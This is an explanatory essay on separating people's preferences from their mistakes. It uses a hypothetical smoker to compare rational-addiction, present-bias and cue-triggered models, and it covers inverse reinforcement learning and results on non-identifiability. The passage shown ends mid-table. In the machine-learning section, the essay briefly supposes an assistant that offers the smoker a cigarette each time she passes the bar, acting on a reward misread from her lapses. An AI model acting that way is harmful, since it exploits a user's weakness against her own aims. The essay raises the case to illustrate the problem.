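# Inferring true preferences from behaviour that includes occasional mistakes

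## Preferences, choices and mistakes

People's behaviour is the main evidence of what they want, but it is imperfect because people sometimes act against their own aims. Economists face this problem when they judge whether a tax or a ban leaves people better off, and artificial intelligence researchers face it when they try to build machines that learn a person's goals by watching her act. Both groups need to separate a person's preferences from her mistakes. Her preferences are what she would choose if her decision process worked properly, and her mistakes are choices that depart from those preferences.

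At the start of every week, a hypothetical smoker intends to abstain. Over 100 weeks in which nothing holds her to that intention, she smokes in 20. In some other weeks, a clinic offers, for 10 dollars, to make smoking impossible until the week is over. This is a commitment, a costly step taken in advance to remove a later option. She buys it whenever it is offered.

Someone who wants to help her has to decide why she smoked in the 20 weeks. She may have preferred to smoke. Her preferences may conflict over time, so that the plan she makes on Sunday no longer appeals to her by Thursday. Or she may have made a mistake, and smoked even though she preferred not to at the time.

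### Three readings of a lapse

*A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1988) treats addiction as a consistent plan to maximise lifetime utility, a measure of how well outcomes satisfy a person's preferences. In the model, a smoker's utility depends on her smoking, her other consumption and a stock of past smoking, which grows when she smokes and decays over time. A larger stock makes her worse off, but it also makes the next cigarette more valuable to her. A smoker with foresight takes both effects into account. The full price of a cigarette is then its shop price plus the money value of the future harm, and she smokes when the cigarette is worth more to her than that. Stressful events such as divorce or unemployment can raise its worth. On this account, the smoker's 20 weeks would be stressful ones, and smoking would be her best response to them.

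Her intention to abstain does not refute this account. Becker and Murphy compared smokers who say they want to quit but cannot with single people who say they want to marry but cannot. On their view, both will change once they find a way to raise the long-term benefits far enough above the short-term drawbacks. Failed attempts to quit are experiments with methods that did not suit the person. A helper who accepts this should give the smoker accurate information, perhaps help her find a less painful way to stop, and otherwise leave her alone. Becker and Murphy granted that addicts are often unhappy, but argued that preventing them from using would make them unhappier.

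The 10 dollars are harder to reconcile with consistent planning. Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, distinguished quitting aids, which make abstaining less unpleasant, from self-control devices, which make smoking less attractive. A consistent planner may well pay for a quitting aid, but she generally has no use for a self-control device, since she already chooses what she prefers from the options she has. Some economists have kept the assumption of rationality by adding that the mere presence of a temptation can be unpleasant, in which case she pays to be rid of the discomfort.

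Present bias, the habit of giving extra weight to immediate costs and benefits, explains the payment more directly. O’Donoghue and Rabin (2002), in *Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences*, used a standard formula for it. At time $t$ a person values her present and future utilities $u$ as

$$U_t = u_t + \beta\,(\delta u_{t+1} + \delta^2 u_{t+2} + \dots)$$

Here $\delta$ is an ordinary discount factor, which reduces the weight of each further period by the same proportion, and $\beta$ is the present-bias parameter. The person keeps to her plans when $\beta$ equals 1, but a value below 1 further reduces the weight of everything after the present.

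Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.6 and $\delta$ is 1, and that in a bad week smoking on Thursday brings the smoker 10 units of immediate pleasure and 15 units of later harm. On Sunday both are in the future, so she discounts both. Smoking is then worth 0.6 × (10 − 15) = −3, and she plans to abstain. On Thursday she discounts only the harm, so smoking is worth 10 − 0.6 × 15 = 1, and she smokes. In an ordinary week, when the pleasure is only 6, smoking on Thursday is worth −3 and she abstains as planned. O'Donoghue and Rabin call a person who foresees such reversals sophisticated and one who does not naive. A fully naive smoker would see no reason to spend 10 dollars on Sunday, so the payment suggests that this smoker has some idea that her preference may reverse on Thursday.

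A helper who accepts this reading would offer her ways to commit in advance, or make smoking more expensive at the moment of choice. With the numbers above, an immediate charge worth slightly more than 1 unit would stop every lapse. Gruber and Köszegi added present bias to Becker and Murphy's model and calculated that the best cigarette tax would be at least a dollar a pack higher than under rational addiction, because it should also cover the harm that smokers do to themselves. They put that harm at about 30 dollars a pack, a hundred times the estimated harm to other people. Yet the two models imply very similar behaviour. In both, smokers can cut down before an expected price rise, and Gruber and Köszegi found that American smokers did so after their state had enacted a tax increase but before it took effect. They could not tell the models apart with their data, so the higher tax rests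 on an untested assumption about discounting and on a decision to favour Sunday's preferences over Thursday's.

*Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2004) starts from the premise that addicts' use is often a mistake. Experience makes people sensitive to cues, which are features of their surroundings associated with past use, and a cue can trigger use they do not want. Addicts know this and try to manage it. In the model, a cue can move the smoker from a cold mode, in which she chooses according to her preferences, into a hot mode, in which she smokes regardless of them. She might light a cigarette when she walks past the bar where she used to smoke, even though she still prefers to abstain. Buying the commitment is then a sensible precaution against smoking by mistake.

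In *From neuroscience to public policy* (2005), Bernheim and Rangel recommended measures that counter cues or let people restrict their own future choices: limits on advertising, disturbing pictures on cigarette packs, subsidised treatment, and selling a drug only to people who ordered it the day before. They were wary of taxes, because compulsive use responds much less to price than deliberate use does. If a smoker lapses in 20 weeks out of 100, and only because of cues, a tax of 5 dollars on each of those weeks takes 100 dollars from her and prevents no lapses. In preliminary simulations of a cigarette-like substance, leaving aside harm to others, Bernheim and Rangel found that the best policy was a subsidy of 17 percent of the price. Gruber and Köszegi agreed with them that people smoke too much, but wanted a higher tax on cigarettes.

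### Revealed preference and the London pedestrian

Economists have traditionally settled such disputes with two principles, both described by Bernheim and Rangel. Individual sovereignty is the principle that each person is the best judge of what is good for her. Revealed preference is the principle that people's choices show what they prefer. If someone drinks Coke rather than Pepsi, the economist infers that he likes Coke better. Economists have trusted choices over surveys partly because people misreport themselves. For example, Bernheim and Rangel point out that pornography accounts for a large share of internet use, yet few people admit to enjoying it. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) call revealed preference the official way economists have assessed well-being, and note that it assumes that people are completely rational.

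Applied to the smoker, the two principles lead back to rational addiction. She smoked in 20 weeks, so in 20 weeks she wanted to.

Bernheim and Rangel give the counterexample of American visitors to London, many of whom are injured or killed because they look only left before stepping into the street, even though they know traffic comes from the right. An economist who held strictly to revealed preference would have to conclude that these visitors like looking left or enjoy pain. An economist who also held to individual sovereignty would have no grounds for stopping a visitor from stepping in front of a truck, even though almost any visitor would be grateful to be stopped.

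The case is persuasive because so little about it is in doubt. The visitor wants to cross safely, he knows the relevant fact, and a habit learned at home explains why he fails to use it. His behaviour even gives evidence of his aim, since a person indifferent to traffic would not look at all. Kőszegi and Rabin point out more generally that behaviour can reveal preferences that it does not satisfy. Once we know the mistake, we can also see how to help without stopping anyone from crossing. Many corners have the words "Look right!" on the pavement, according to a passage from the book *Nudge* quoted in the blog post *Looking Both Ways* (Sinosplice, 2009).

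The smoker's aim is in dispute. Nobody wants to be hit by a truck, but many people enjoy smoking and accept the risk. An observer therefore cannot classify her lapses as mistakes just because smoking is harmful, and needs another way to find out in how many of the 20 weeks she acted against her preferences.

### Structural models, identification and auxiliary data

Economists approach the question with a structural model, a mathematical account of how preferences, beliefs and errors produce choices. The model contains unknown quantities, and the economist estimates them by looking for the values that best fit the data. A very small structural model of the smoker has two unknowns. Let $q$ be the share of weeks in which she prefers to smoke and does so, and let $h$ be the share in which she prefers to abstain but a cue makes her smoke. The model implies that

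$$q + h = 0.20$$

A quantity is identified if only one value of it fits the data, however much data there is. Neither $q$ nor $h$ is identified here, because the record fits a smoker who never errs ($q = 0.20$, $h = 0$), one who errs in every lapse ($q = 0$, $h = 0.20$), and every mixture in between. Another thousand weeks of the same record would let us measure the total more precisely, but not divide it between $q$ and $h$. Bernheim and Rangel concede that, in general, they know of no objective way to count mistakes if one must allow that people always prefer what they choose.

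They propose to bring in auxiliary data, meaning evidence other than the choices to be explained. One of their suggestions is the rate at which people start smoking again within a week of deciding to quit unconditionally. For the invented smoker, the auxiliary data are her weekly intentions and her payments to the clinic. If her intention on Sunday matches what she will prefer all week, then $q$ is zero and all 20 lapses are mistakes. But it is a substantial assumption that the two match. A defender of rational addiction would answer that something happened on Wednesday that gave her good reason to change her mind.

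The smoker's record alone predicts about 20 smoking weeks in the next 100. Inferring her preferences is still useful, for two reasons given in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of economic and machine-learning methods. A summary of past behaviour is a poor guide to the effects of an untried policy, and it cannot be used to tell whether a policy makes people better off. The survey cites work by Gillingham and colleagues on Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily and has seldom changed the tax. They estimated Danish drivers' preferences and used the estimates to simulate other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol could benefit most citizens, raise revenue and reduce emissions. For the smoker, a complete ban would end all 20 smoking weeks. It would harm her in the weeks that belong to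 $q$ and help her in those that belong to $h$, so judging the ban requires knowing how many weeks belong to each.

### The same problem in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers usually use a Markov decision process to describe a person who makes a series of choices. Economists who study dynamic discrete choice, meaning sequences of choices among a few options, use the same framework.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
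|---|---|---|
| State, $s$ | The situation at the time of choice | She has abstained for three weeks and is near the bar |
| Action, $a$ | What the agent can do | Smoke or abstain |
| Transition, $p(s' \mid s,a)$ | The chance of each next state, given the present state and action | Smoking this week makes strong cravings likelier next week |
| Reward, $r(s,a)$ | The immediate value of an action in a state; the economist's utility | The pleasure of a cigarette, less its price |
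| Discount factor, $\delta$ | The weight on next period's reward relative to this period's | At 0.99, a benefit next week counts for 1 percent less than one today |
| Policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$ | The probability of each action in each state | Near the bar she smokes half the time, at home almost never |

An action can be pleasant now and costly later, so the agent needs to compare total values. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the immediate reward of an action plus the discounted value of everything expected to follow. A perfect planner always takes the action with the highest $Q$. Real people do not behave so regularly, and both fields commonly use the softmax formula instead:

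$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\sigma)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(Q(s,a')/\sigma)}$$

Better actions are more likely, and $\sigma$ sets how random the choices are. If the smoker faces the same two values every week, a smoking rate of 20 percent means that abstaining is worth 1.39$\sigma$ more to her than smoking. If the gap were twice as large, she would smoke in about 6 weeks of 100.

The randomness in the formula can be interpreted in two ways, which predict the same smoking rate. In the economic version that Rawat and Rust describe, $\sigma$ reflects influences on the person's reward that she can see and the observer cannot, such as her mood. She then takes the best action every time, so smoking was best in the 20 weeks when she lapsed. Machine-learning researchers often use the same formula, under the name Boltzmann rationality, for an agent who makes errors, but less often when they would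 lose more reward. Under this interpretation, abstaining was better in all 100 weeks and her 20 lapses were mistakes.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a programmer supplies the reward, and the machine finds a good policy by trial and error. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the inverse problem for behaviour assumed to be optimal. The two intended uses were teaching a machine a skill from an expert's example and discovering what a natural system is optimising. For the smoker, the task is to find the rewards for smoking and abstaining that would explain the log of her states and actions. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem "inherently ill-posed", because several reward functions can lead to the same optimal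 policy.

AI researchers accept the difficulty of inferring rewards from behaviour because for many tasks nobody can write the reward down. In chess, the reward is simply 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Rawat and Rust, citing Christiano and colleagues, note that there is no comparable reward for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. Learning the reward from people can work at a very large scale. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and recommendations based on the results improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

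Occasional wrong turns have little effect on an estimate of a traveller's preferences if the turns go in all directions. If the smoker's lapses are triggered by cues, however, they all go in the same direction and happen in the same places. A program that assumed her behaviour was optimal would infer that she values having a cigarette near the bar, and an assistant built to pursue that reward would offer her one each time she walked past.

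## The model of cue-triggered mistakes

Bernheim and Rangel's 2004 model assumes that addicts often use by mistake, that past use makes them sensitive to cues that trigger these mistakes, and that they know they are sensitive. The model therefore doesn't treat every choice as a preference, as an assistant would if it offered the smoker a cigarette outside the bar.

If cues trigger mistakes, an observer should expect lapses to cluster in familiar surroundings and among people with a long history of use. For instance, American soldiers who were addicted to heroin or opium at the end of the Vietnam War relapsed much less after returning home than other young male addicts did over the same period. Bernheim and Rangel think a plausible reason is that home had fewer reminders of the drug. If addicts expect to make mistakes, the precautions they take are also evidence of those mistakes.

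### A forecast that drugs distort

The case for calling some substance use a mistake rests on research into how the brain predicts reward. Bernheim and Rangel describe a fast process, which they call the hedonic forecasting mechanism, that learns which actions have brought pleasure in which surroundings. It involves no reasoning and forecasts only the near future. Slower processes in the frontal cortex can consider distant consequences and override the forecast, an ability known as cognitive control.

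Experiments, often on monkeys, show how the forecast develops. The experimenter presents a signal and delivers a reward a few seconds later. At first the mesolimbic dopamine system, the brain circuit that Bernheim and Rangel take to be the forecasting mechanism, fires when the reward arrives. After repeated trials it fires at the signal instead, in proportion to the size of the coming reward. If the experimenter then increases the reward, the system fires at both moments, and its response to the reward reflects the difference between the expected and the actual amount. With further trials the response to the signal grows and the response to the reward disappears.

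For ordinary rewards, the forecast matches experience. But addictive drugs trigger dopamine firing directly, regardless of how much pleasure they give, so the brain learns to forecast more pleasure than they give. When an addict later meets a cue, this forecast produces a craving. She can try to resist the craving, but she cannot consciously correct the forecast, and stronger cravings are harder to resist.

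The most relevant experiments separate "wanting", the impulse to obtain something, from "liking", the pleasure of having it. Researchers measured liking in rats by the faces the rats made when they tasted sweet and sour things. Amphetamine injected into one part of the dopamine system increased the rats' wanting but not their liking. Drugs that block dopamine did not change the pleasure reported by people who used amphetamine or nicotine. A strong craving is therefore poor evidence that a person will enjoy what she craves.

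Neuroscientists who simulate addiction still widely assume, as this account does, that drugs distort the dopamine signals from which the brain learns. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* argues that such models neglect the psychological and social sides of drug use and struggle to predict relapse or recovery. *Addiction and the Brain: Development, Not Disease* rejects the view that the brain changes seen in addicts amount to a disease. This objection has some force, because all learning changes the brain and a changed brain need not be faulty. The experiments on wanting and liking are better evidence of a fault, since they show an impulse growing without the pleasure it is supposed to predict. But they cannot show whether smoking a particular cigarette is a mistake. Bernheim and Rangel accept that a person's slower reasoning may agree with the impulse, in which case using the drug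 can be rational.

The mathematics does not depend on the details of the neuroscience. Bernheim and Rangel (2002) presented an earlier version of the theory in *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes*, where they attributed mistakes mainly to attention. A cue fills the addict's mind with thoughts of the drug, and she fails to consider other options or the consequences. Their evidence included Walter Mischel's experiments, in which children could have a small prize at once or a better one if they waited. The children waited longer when the small prize was covered. Both versions of the theory represent a mistake as a chance that a person will use the drug whatever her preferences.

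### States, activities and plans

The model divides life into periods, which we can think of as weeks. A whole number $s$, the addictive state, summarises the smoker's past use and is 0 if she has never smoked. Smoking in a period raises $s$ by one, up to a maximum of $S$. Once she has smoked, abstaining for a period lowers $s$ by one, but never below 1, because 0 means she has never smoked.

She starts each week in the cold mode and chooses one of three activities. Exposure means living as she likes, including going to parties and bars. Avoidance means staying away from cues, for example by spending the evening at home. Rehabilitation, such as a stay in a residential clinic, guarantees that she abstains. Three quantities describe each activity $a$ in each state $s$.

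| Symbol | Meaning | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| $u_s^a$ | Baseline payoff: her well-being that week, apart from the drug | Highest for exposure and lowest for rehabilitation; falls in higher states as health and income suffer |
| $b_s^a$ | Benefit from use: the extra well-being that using the drug adds that week | Rises with the addictive state |
| $p_s^a$ | Hot-mode probability: the chance that cues make her use the drug regardless of her preferences | Zero in state 0 and in rehabilitation; otherwise rises with the state, and is higher for exposure than for avoidance |

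In the model, abstaining lowers the state and therefore the hot-mode probability. Evidence on craving complicates this assumption. Treloar Padovano and Miranda studied drinkers in their everyday surroundings and found that, among those with alcohol dependence, craving near visible alcohol grew with more days of continuous abstinence (Brown University, *Drs. Treloar Padovano and Miranda recently published a paper in Addiction Biology*, 2020). A person may get better at resisting while the craving grows, but the finding suggests that the risk of a mistake may not start to fall as soon as someone stops drinking.

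The smoker also decides whether she intends to smoke. Only four of the six combinations of activity and intention are worth considering, because rehabilitation rules out smoking and someone who intends to smoke has no reason to give up the pleasures of exposure. She can choose exposure and smoke, choose exposure and try to abstain, choose avoidance and try to abstain, or enter rehabilitation. If she tries to abstain, she succeeds unless a cue puts her into the hot mode.

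In the hot mode, a smoker always smokes, whatever the price. This is a considerable simplification, since neuroscience suggests that impulse and control compete and that either could win. The economist George Loewenstein proposed a different kind of hot mode, in which people maximise a false utility function and could still decide not to smoke if the price were high enough. The advantage of Bernheim and Rangel's version is that a single probability covers every mistake.

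### The value equation

Let $V_s$ be the total value, now and in the future, that the smoker can expect in state $s$ if she plans as well as possible. Once she has smoked at least once, Bernheim and Rangel write it as

$$V_s=\max_{(a,x)}\Big\{u_s^a+\sigma_s^{a,x}b_s^a+\delta\big[(1-\sigma_s^{a,x})V_{\max\{1,s-1\}}+\sigma_s^{a,x}V_{\min\{S,s+1\}}\big]\Big\}$$

Her plan is a pair $(a,x)$, where $a$ is the activity and $x$ is 1 if she intends to smoke and 0 if she intends to abstain. The activities are exposure ($E$), avoidance ($A$) and rehabilitation ($R$). The maximum is over the four plans $(E,1)$, $(E,0)$, $(A,0)$ and $(R,0)$.

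The term $\sigma_s^{a,x}$ is the probability that she ends up smoking. It equals 1 if she intends to smoke, and the hot-mode probability $p_s^a$ if she intends to abstain. This is the main difference from a standard model of choice, in which a person who decides to abstain always does.

The rest of the expression is her expected payoff from a plan. She receives the baseline payoff $u_s^a$ whether or not she smokes, plus the benefit from smoking multiplied by the chance that she smokes. The benefit counts in full even when she smokes by mistake, because an unintended cigarette can still be pleasant. The square brackets contain the expected value of her future, which starts one state lower if she abstains and one state higher if she smokes. The discount factor $\delta$ converts this to present value.

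Her decision about smoking comes down to a comparison between the benefit and the future loss. Write the loss as

$$L_s=\delta\big(V_{\max\{1,s-1\}}-V_{\min\{S,s+1\}}\big)$$

The loss $L_s$ is how much worse her future looks if she smokes this week than if she abstains. She intends to smoke when the benefit $b_s^E$ is at least as large as $L_s$. When the loss is larger than the benefit, smoking is a mistake that leaves her worse off by the difference. A cue has no effect on someone who was going to smoke anyway.

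### One week worked by hand

Suppose the smoker is in state 10 and $\delta$ is 0.9. If she abstains, she will start next week in state 9, which is worth 100. If she smokes, she will start in state 11, which is worth 80. In present value these futures are worth 90 and 72, so the future loss from smoking is 18.

Her baseline payoff is 10 with exposure, 8 with avoidance and 3 in rehabilitation, after paying for it. Smoking adds 3. She enters the hot mode with probability 0.4 with exposure and 0.2 with avoidance.

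| Plan | This week | Future, in present value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure, intending to smoke | 10 + 3 = 13 | 72 | 85 |
| Exposure, trying to abstain | 10 + 0.4 × 3 = 11.2 | 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 72 = 82.8 | 94 |
| Avoidance, trying to abstain | 8 + 0.2 × 3 = 8.6 | 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 72 = 86.4 | 95 |
| Rehabilitation | 3 | 90 | 93 |

She chooses avoidance. A mistaken cigarette would bring 3 units of benefit and 18 of future loss, a net loss of 15. Avoiding cues lowers the chance of this mistake by 0.2, which is worth 3 units, and she gives up only 2 units of enjoyment to do it. Rehabilitation would remove the remaining risk, which is worth another 3 units, but she would have to give up 5 more. She would, however, give up as much as 3 units for a clinic that made smoking impossible and otherwise left her week unchanged.

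Even with the best available plan, she has a 20 percent chance of smoking. This matches the rate in the invented record of 20 lapses in 100 weeks, and here every lapse is a mistake.

### When there are no mistakes, or nobody expects them

Now suppose that the probability of cues triggering the hot mode is zero. If we keep the future values as they were, exposure with abstention is worth 10 + 90 = 100, avoidance is worth 98 and rehabilitation is still worth 93. She goes to the party and does not smoke, because avoidance is worth 2 units less and there is no risk of mistaken smoking for it to prevent.

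In every state, exposure is the most enjoyable activity, so a person who always carries out her intentions never chooses avoidance or rehabilitation. She weighs the benefit of use against the future loss, as in Becker and Murphy's model, except that the measure of past use rises and falls in steps. Rational addiction is therefore a special case of the model, and much of the disagreement between the two theories is about whether the hot-mode probability is zero.

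A defender of rational addiction might reply that people enter clinics to get away from cues, because cravings are unpleasant. Bernheim and Rangel answer that patients would then prefer a clinic that also supplied the drug on request, in case they had cravings anyway. They report that many addicts enter clinics because they expect cravings and want to control their reactions.

People also take precautions only if they know they are prone to mistakes. Suppose the smoker has the hot-mode probabilities in the table but believes they are zero. She calculates that exposure has a value of 100, goes to the party intending to abstain, and has a 40 percent chance of smoking. Like someone who never makes mistakes, she sees no reason to pay for avoidance or rehabilitation. A refusal to pay for help can therefore mean either that a person has no problem or that she doesn't know she has one.

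Bernheim and Rangel defend their assumption of awareness with evidence that users look ahead. Besides the smokers who cut down before a price rise, they mention drug users who enter detoxification only to make their next high more intense. These examples show foresight about prices and the drug's effects, but a person with that foresight can still misjudge how she will behave near the bar. Loewenstein argued that addiction arises only if people misunderstand themselves to some degree, but in Bernheim and Rangel's model it can arise even when they understand themselves perfectly, because knowing the risk of a mistake does not remove it.

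### How the risk of mistakes changes behaviour

Bernheim and Rangel prove several results about how behaviour responds to a change in the probability of entering the hot mode. To state these results, they rank the four plans from most to least disposed to use: exposure with intended use, exposure with attempted abstention, avoidance, and rehabilitation. The results give only the direction in which people move along this ranking, and a change in the probability can be too small to alter anyone's plan.

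Suppose the hot-mode probability rises only in state 20. People in lower states become less disposed to use, because ending up in state 20 is now worse. People in higher states become more disposed to use, because they would have to pass through state 20 on the way down, and recovery is now less likely to last.

If exposure becomes more likely to trigger the hot mode in every state, people who have never used the drug become more reluctant to start. Those who do start use it intentionally over a shorter range of low states. However, the range of states at the top of the scale in which people have stopped trying to abstain, which Bernheim and Rangel call resignation, becomes longer.

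Suppose a heavily addicted smoker in state 40 gets 9 units of benefit from a cigarette now, and the present value of her future is 45 if she abstains this week and 40 if she smokes. Abstaining gains her little because she will probably lapse again soon. The future loss from smoking is only 5, less than the benefit, so she smokes intentionally. If a treatment made mistakes rarer in lower states, her future might be worth 55 after abstaining and 42 after smoking. The loss would then be 13, more than the benefit, and she would try to stop.

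Resignation makes mistakes harder to count. The smoker in state 40 chooses in the cold mode and does what is best for her in the circumstances, so her smoking counts as a preference in the model, even though she smokes because she expects future attempts to abstain to fail. An economist who counted only the cigarettes smoked in the hot mode would underestimate how much cues harm her.

Cues do no harm to someone who would always want to use the drug. Bernheim and Rangel prove that if constant use is the best plan when the probability of entering the hot mode is positive, it is also the best plan when that probability is zero. But anyone who would rather abstain in a state where a cue could trigger the hot mode is worse off there than she would be without it.

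Better rehabilitation reduces use among the most heavily addicted people, but it can increase use among those not yet addicted enough to seek treatment, because it makes addiction less frightening.

### Simulated users of heroin and cigarettes

To find out what the model implies over a lifetime, Bernheim and Rangel (2005) simulated users of a heroin-like and a cigarette-like substance. Each lifetime lasted 2,000 weeks, or about 40 years. Users could be in any of 51 addictive states, numbered 0 to 50. A person who suffered no harm from drugs had an income of 800 dollars a week.

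In the simulated model, unlike the basic one, passing moods influenced decisions, so two people in the same state could choose differently. People also moved between states more slowly. A week of use had a 5 percent chance of moving a person up one state, and a week of abstention had the same chance of moving her down one. Avoidance halved the probability of unwanted use.

| | Heroin-like substance | Cigarette-like substance |
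|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions** | | |
| Maximum weekly probability of unwanted use | 80 percent | 25 percent |
| Weekly spending on the substance | 200 dollars | 70 dollars |
| Long-run weekly loss of resources | 400 dollars | 100 dollars |
| Weekly cost of rehabilitation | 250 dollars | 100 dollars |
| **Results** | | |
| Low states | Exposure, with moderate use | Regular, intentional use |
| Middle states | A sharp move to avoidance, then to rehabilitation | Intentional use until about state 25, then attempts to abstain |
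| High states | Resignation, with very frequent use beyond state 35 | Intermittent use, occasional rehabilitation and some resignation |
| Most people after 20 years | In fairly low states | In moderately high states |
| Change in use after a 1 percent price rise | A fall of 0.97 percent | Close to zero |

Users of the heroin-like substance start to avoid cues early, between states 5 and 10, and are very likely to enter rehabilitation between states 15 and 30. As a result, most of them stay in fairly low states, but an unlucky few reach states high enough that they stop trying to limit their use.

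With the cigarette-like substance, the smoker becomes sensitive to cues long before she has much reason to stop. The hot-mode probability passes half its maximum by state 6, which a constant smoker reaches after about 120 weeks on average. The damage to her health passes half its maximum only by state 29, after about 580 weeks. For years, then, cues can trigger the hot mode without causing mistakes, because she intends to smoke anyway. She discovers the problem when she tries to quit. These attempts begin at state 25, which Bernheim and Rangel write that constant smokers need nearly 20 years to reach. However, a 5 percent chance of moving up each week implies about 10 years.

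Abstaining is difficult once the hot-mode probability reaches its maximum. A smoker who keeps to her usual life then has about a 2 percent chance of going 13 weeks without a cigarette, or about 18 percent if she avoids cues. She typically alternates between periods of intentional smoking and attempts to abstain.

These results depend on numbers that Bernheim and Rangel assumed. They said that they had not yet carefully calibrated the model to the available data, and called the results "merely suggestive". The 80 and 25 percent figures are not estimates of how often heroin users and smokers make mistakes. Bernheim and Rangel also acknowledged that the simulated smokers respond too little to price, which is a reason for caution about the cigarette subsidy supported by the same simulations.

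In the simulations, the same equation produces casual use, repeated attempts to quit, or resignation, depending on the numbers chosen for the drug. This flexibility makes the model harder to refute, because an economist who is free to choose the numbers can reproduce many histories of drug use.

### Recovery without treatment

Many people overcome an addiction without professional help, which researchers call natural recovery. In *Cognitive factors and changes in individual decision making*, Mocenni, Montefrancesco and Tiezzi (2014) cite studies of people who stopped abusing alcohol. The share who stopped without professional help ranged from about 67 percent in Germany to 77 percent in Canada. In five earlier studies of heroin, the rate of recovery without treatment ranged from 15 to 90 percent. The 90 percent figure comes from veterans returning from Vietnam. Bernheim and Rangel can explain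 the veterans' recovery by the change of surroundings, but the other studies are harder for their model to explain.

In the 2004 model, someone who avoids cues and is lucky can gradually move to lower states. But people in the same state face the same choice at every age, and nothing they learn about addiction alters it. Recovery is also slow in the simulated version, where a smoker in state 30 would need about 480 weeks of abstention, on average, to reach state 6. Her probability of entering the hot mode would then still be more than half its maximum.

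Mocenni and colleagues add a process that they call implicit cognitive appraisal, which competes with the impulse to use. A person's control starts at a level $I_0$. For someone at risk of addiction, this is lower than the initial strength of the impulse. Experience then raises it to

$$I_0+\gamma D$$

Here $D$ is the expected future loss from addiction, measured in years of life lost, and $\gamma$ is how much the person learns from her history and takes that loss into account. The value of $\gamma$ ranges from 0, if she learns nothing, to 1, if she learns perfectly.

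The loss $D$ grows with the addictive state, and also with age, because the person discounts the end of life less as it gets closer. With an annual discount factor of 0.95, a year of life lost 45 years from now has about 10 percent of the weight of a year today, and one lost 15 years from now has about 46 percent. As $D$ grows, control may exceed the impulse, and the hot-mode probability can fall to zero. In this extended model, people with more initial control become less severely addicted and recover sooner after their worst point. Faster learning also leads to earlier recovery.

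What people say about quitting gives the added process some support. In one study that Mocenni and colleagues cite, the two most common reasons for drinking less were weighing the pros and cons, and a major change in lifestyle. Among 106 people who had quit cocaine, 47 percent mentioned health problems and 41 percent mentioned money. But the theory of rational addiction also predicts that people will quit when the downsides become large enough, so these answers do not show that mistakes have become rarer.

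The extension may also predict too much recovery. Mocenni and colleagues show that addiction in their system eventually falls to the lowest state from any starting point, whereas many addicts never recover. They chose the appraisal process to produce recovery and did not estimate its strength from data.

The growing loss $D$ makes mistakes harder to distinguish from preferences, because it reduces both the probability of entering the hot mode and the benefit of using the drug in the cold mode. A man who stops smoking at 50 may have stopped making mistakes, or he may no longer want to smoke, and a record of his cigarettes would look the same either way.

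## What choices alone can identify

Economists and AI researchers have each proved that a record of someone's choices, however detailed, cannot by itself separate their mistakes from their preferences. This holds even if a smoker's record covers what he would do at every price, in every bar and after every possible history, including whether he would pay a clinic to make smoking impossible. To infer what he wants, an observer also has to assume something about how he makes mistakes, although some quite modest assumptions are enough.

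### A rational explanation for any behaviour

Kőszegi and Rabin showed that any behaviour, combined with any claim about which situations make a person better off, is consistent with her maximising a utility function. Their argument relies on people being able to care about the options they had as well as the one they chose. Choices show how a person ranks the options within a set, but not how well off she would be with a different set.

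They illustrate this with an extreme case. Write $u(x \mid M)$ for the utility of getting $x$ when the available options are $M$, and suppose that

$$u(\text{death}\mid\{\text{death}\}) > u(\text{cake}\mid\{\text{cake, death}\}) > u(\text{death}\mid\{\text{cake, death}\})$$

This person chooses the cake whenever she can, yet she would be happiest if a painful early death were her only option. Asking her to choose between a set of options that includes cake and a set that contains only death would not reveal this, because being able to pick the set with cake already gives her a way to avoid death, and she is happiest with no way to avoid it. Common sense rules this case out, but only by adding an assumption about well-being that does not come from her choices.

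Temptation makes the problem more realistic. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer assumed that someone who chooses to keep a tempting option is no worse off for having it. Kőszegi and Rabin object that she might be happier without the option but never give it up, because that would mean admitting she is too weak to resist. Their example is candy, but the same reasoning applies to cigarettes. A smoker who hates admitting weakness would turn down the clinic's offer, and so would a naive smoker or one who feels no temptation. Making cigarettes unavailable could help the first two, but in simple settings their choices would not distinguish them from the smoker who feels no temptation.

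Kőszegi and Rabin also doubt that any data can show whether a person who smoked would have been happier abstaining with the same options available. They think economists don't need to know this. To judge a smoking ban, an economist needs to compare the person's well-being when she can smoke with her well-being when she cannot.

### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a similar result for inverse reinforcement learning. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents her preferences, and a planner $p$, the process that turns the reward function into a policy. The planner may be faulty, and it contains all her biases. The observer knows her policy $\pi$ perfectly, so he can predict what she will do in every state, and he looks for a planner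 and a reward such that

$$p(R)=\pi$$

For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. To prove this, we can choose a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that policy.

Suppose the smoker can either smoke or abstain. She always smokes near the bar and always abstains at home. All five of these accounts fit her behaviour exactly.

| Account | Reward function | Planner |
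|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1 for smoking near the bar and for abstaining at home; 0 otherwise | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 for smoking near the bar and for abstaining at home; 0 otherwise | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Smokes near the bar and abstains at home, whatever the reward |
| Cue-triggered | 1 for abstaining anywhere; 0 for smoking | Takes the highest reward at home; smokes near the bar, whatever the reward |
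| Cue-triggered, with the reward reversed | −1 for abstaining anywhere; 0 for smoking | Takes the lowest reward at home; smokes near the bar, whatever the reward |

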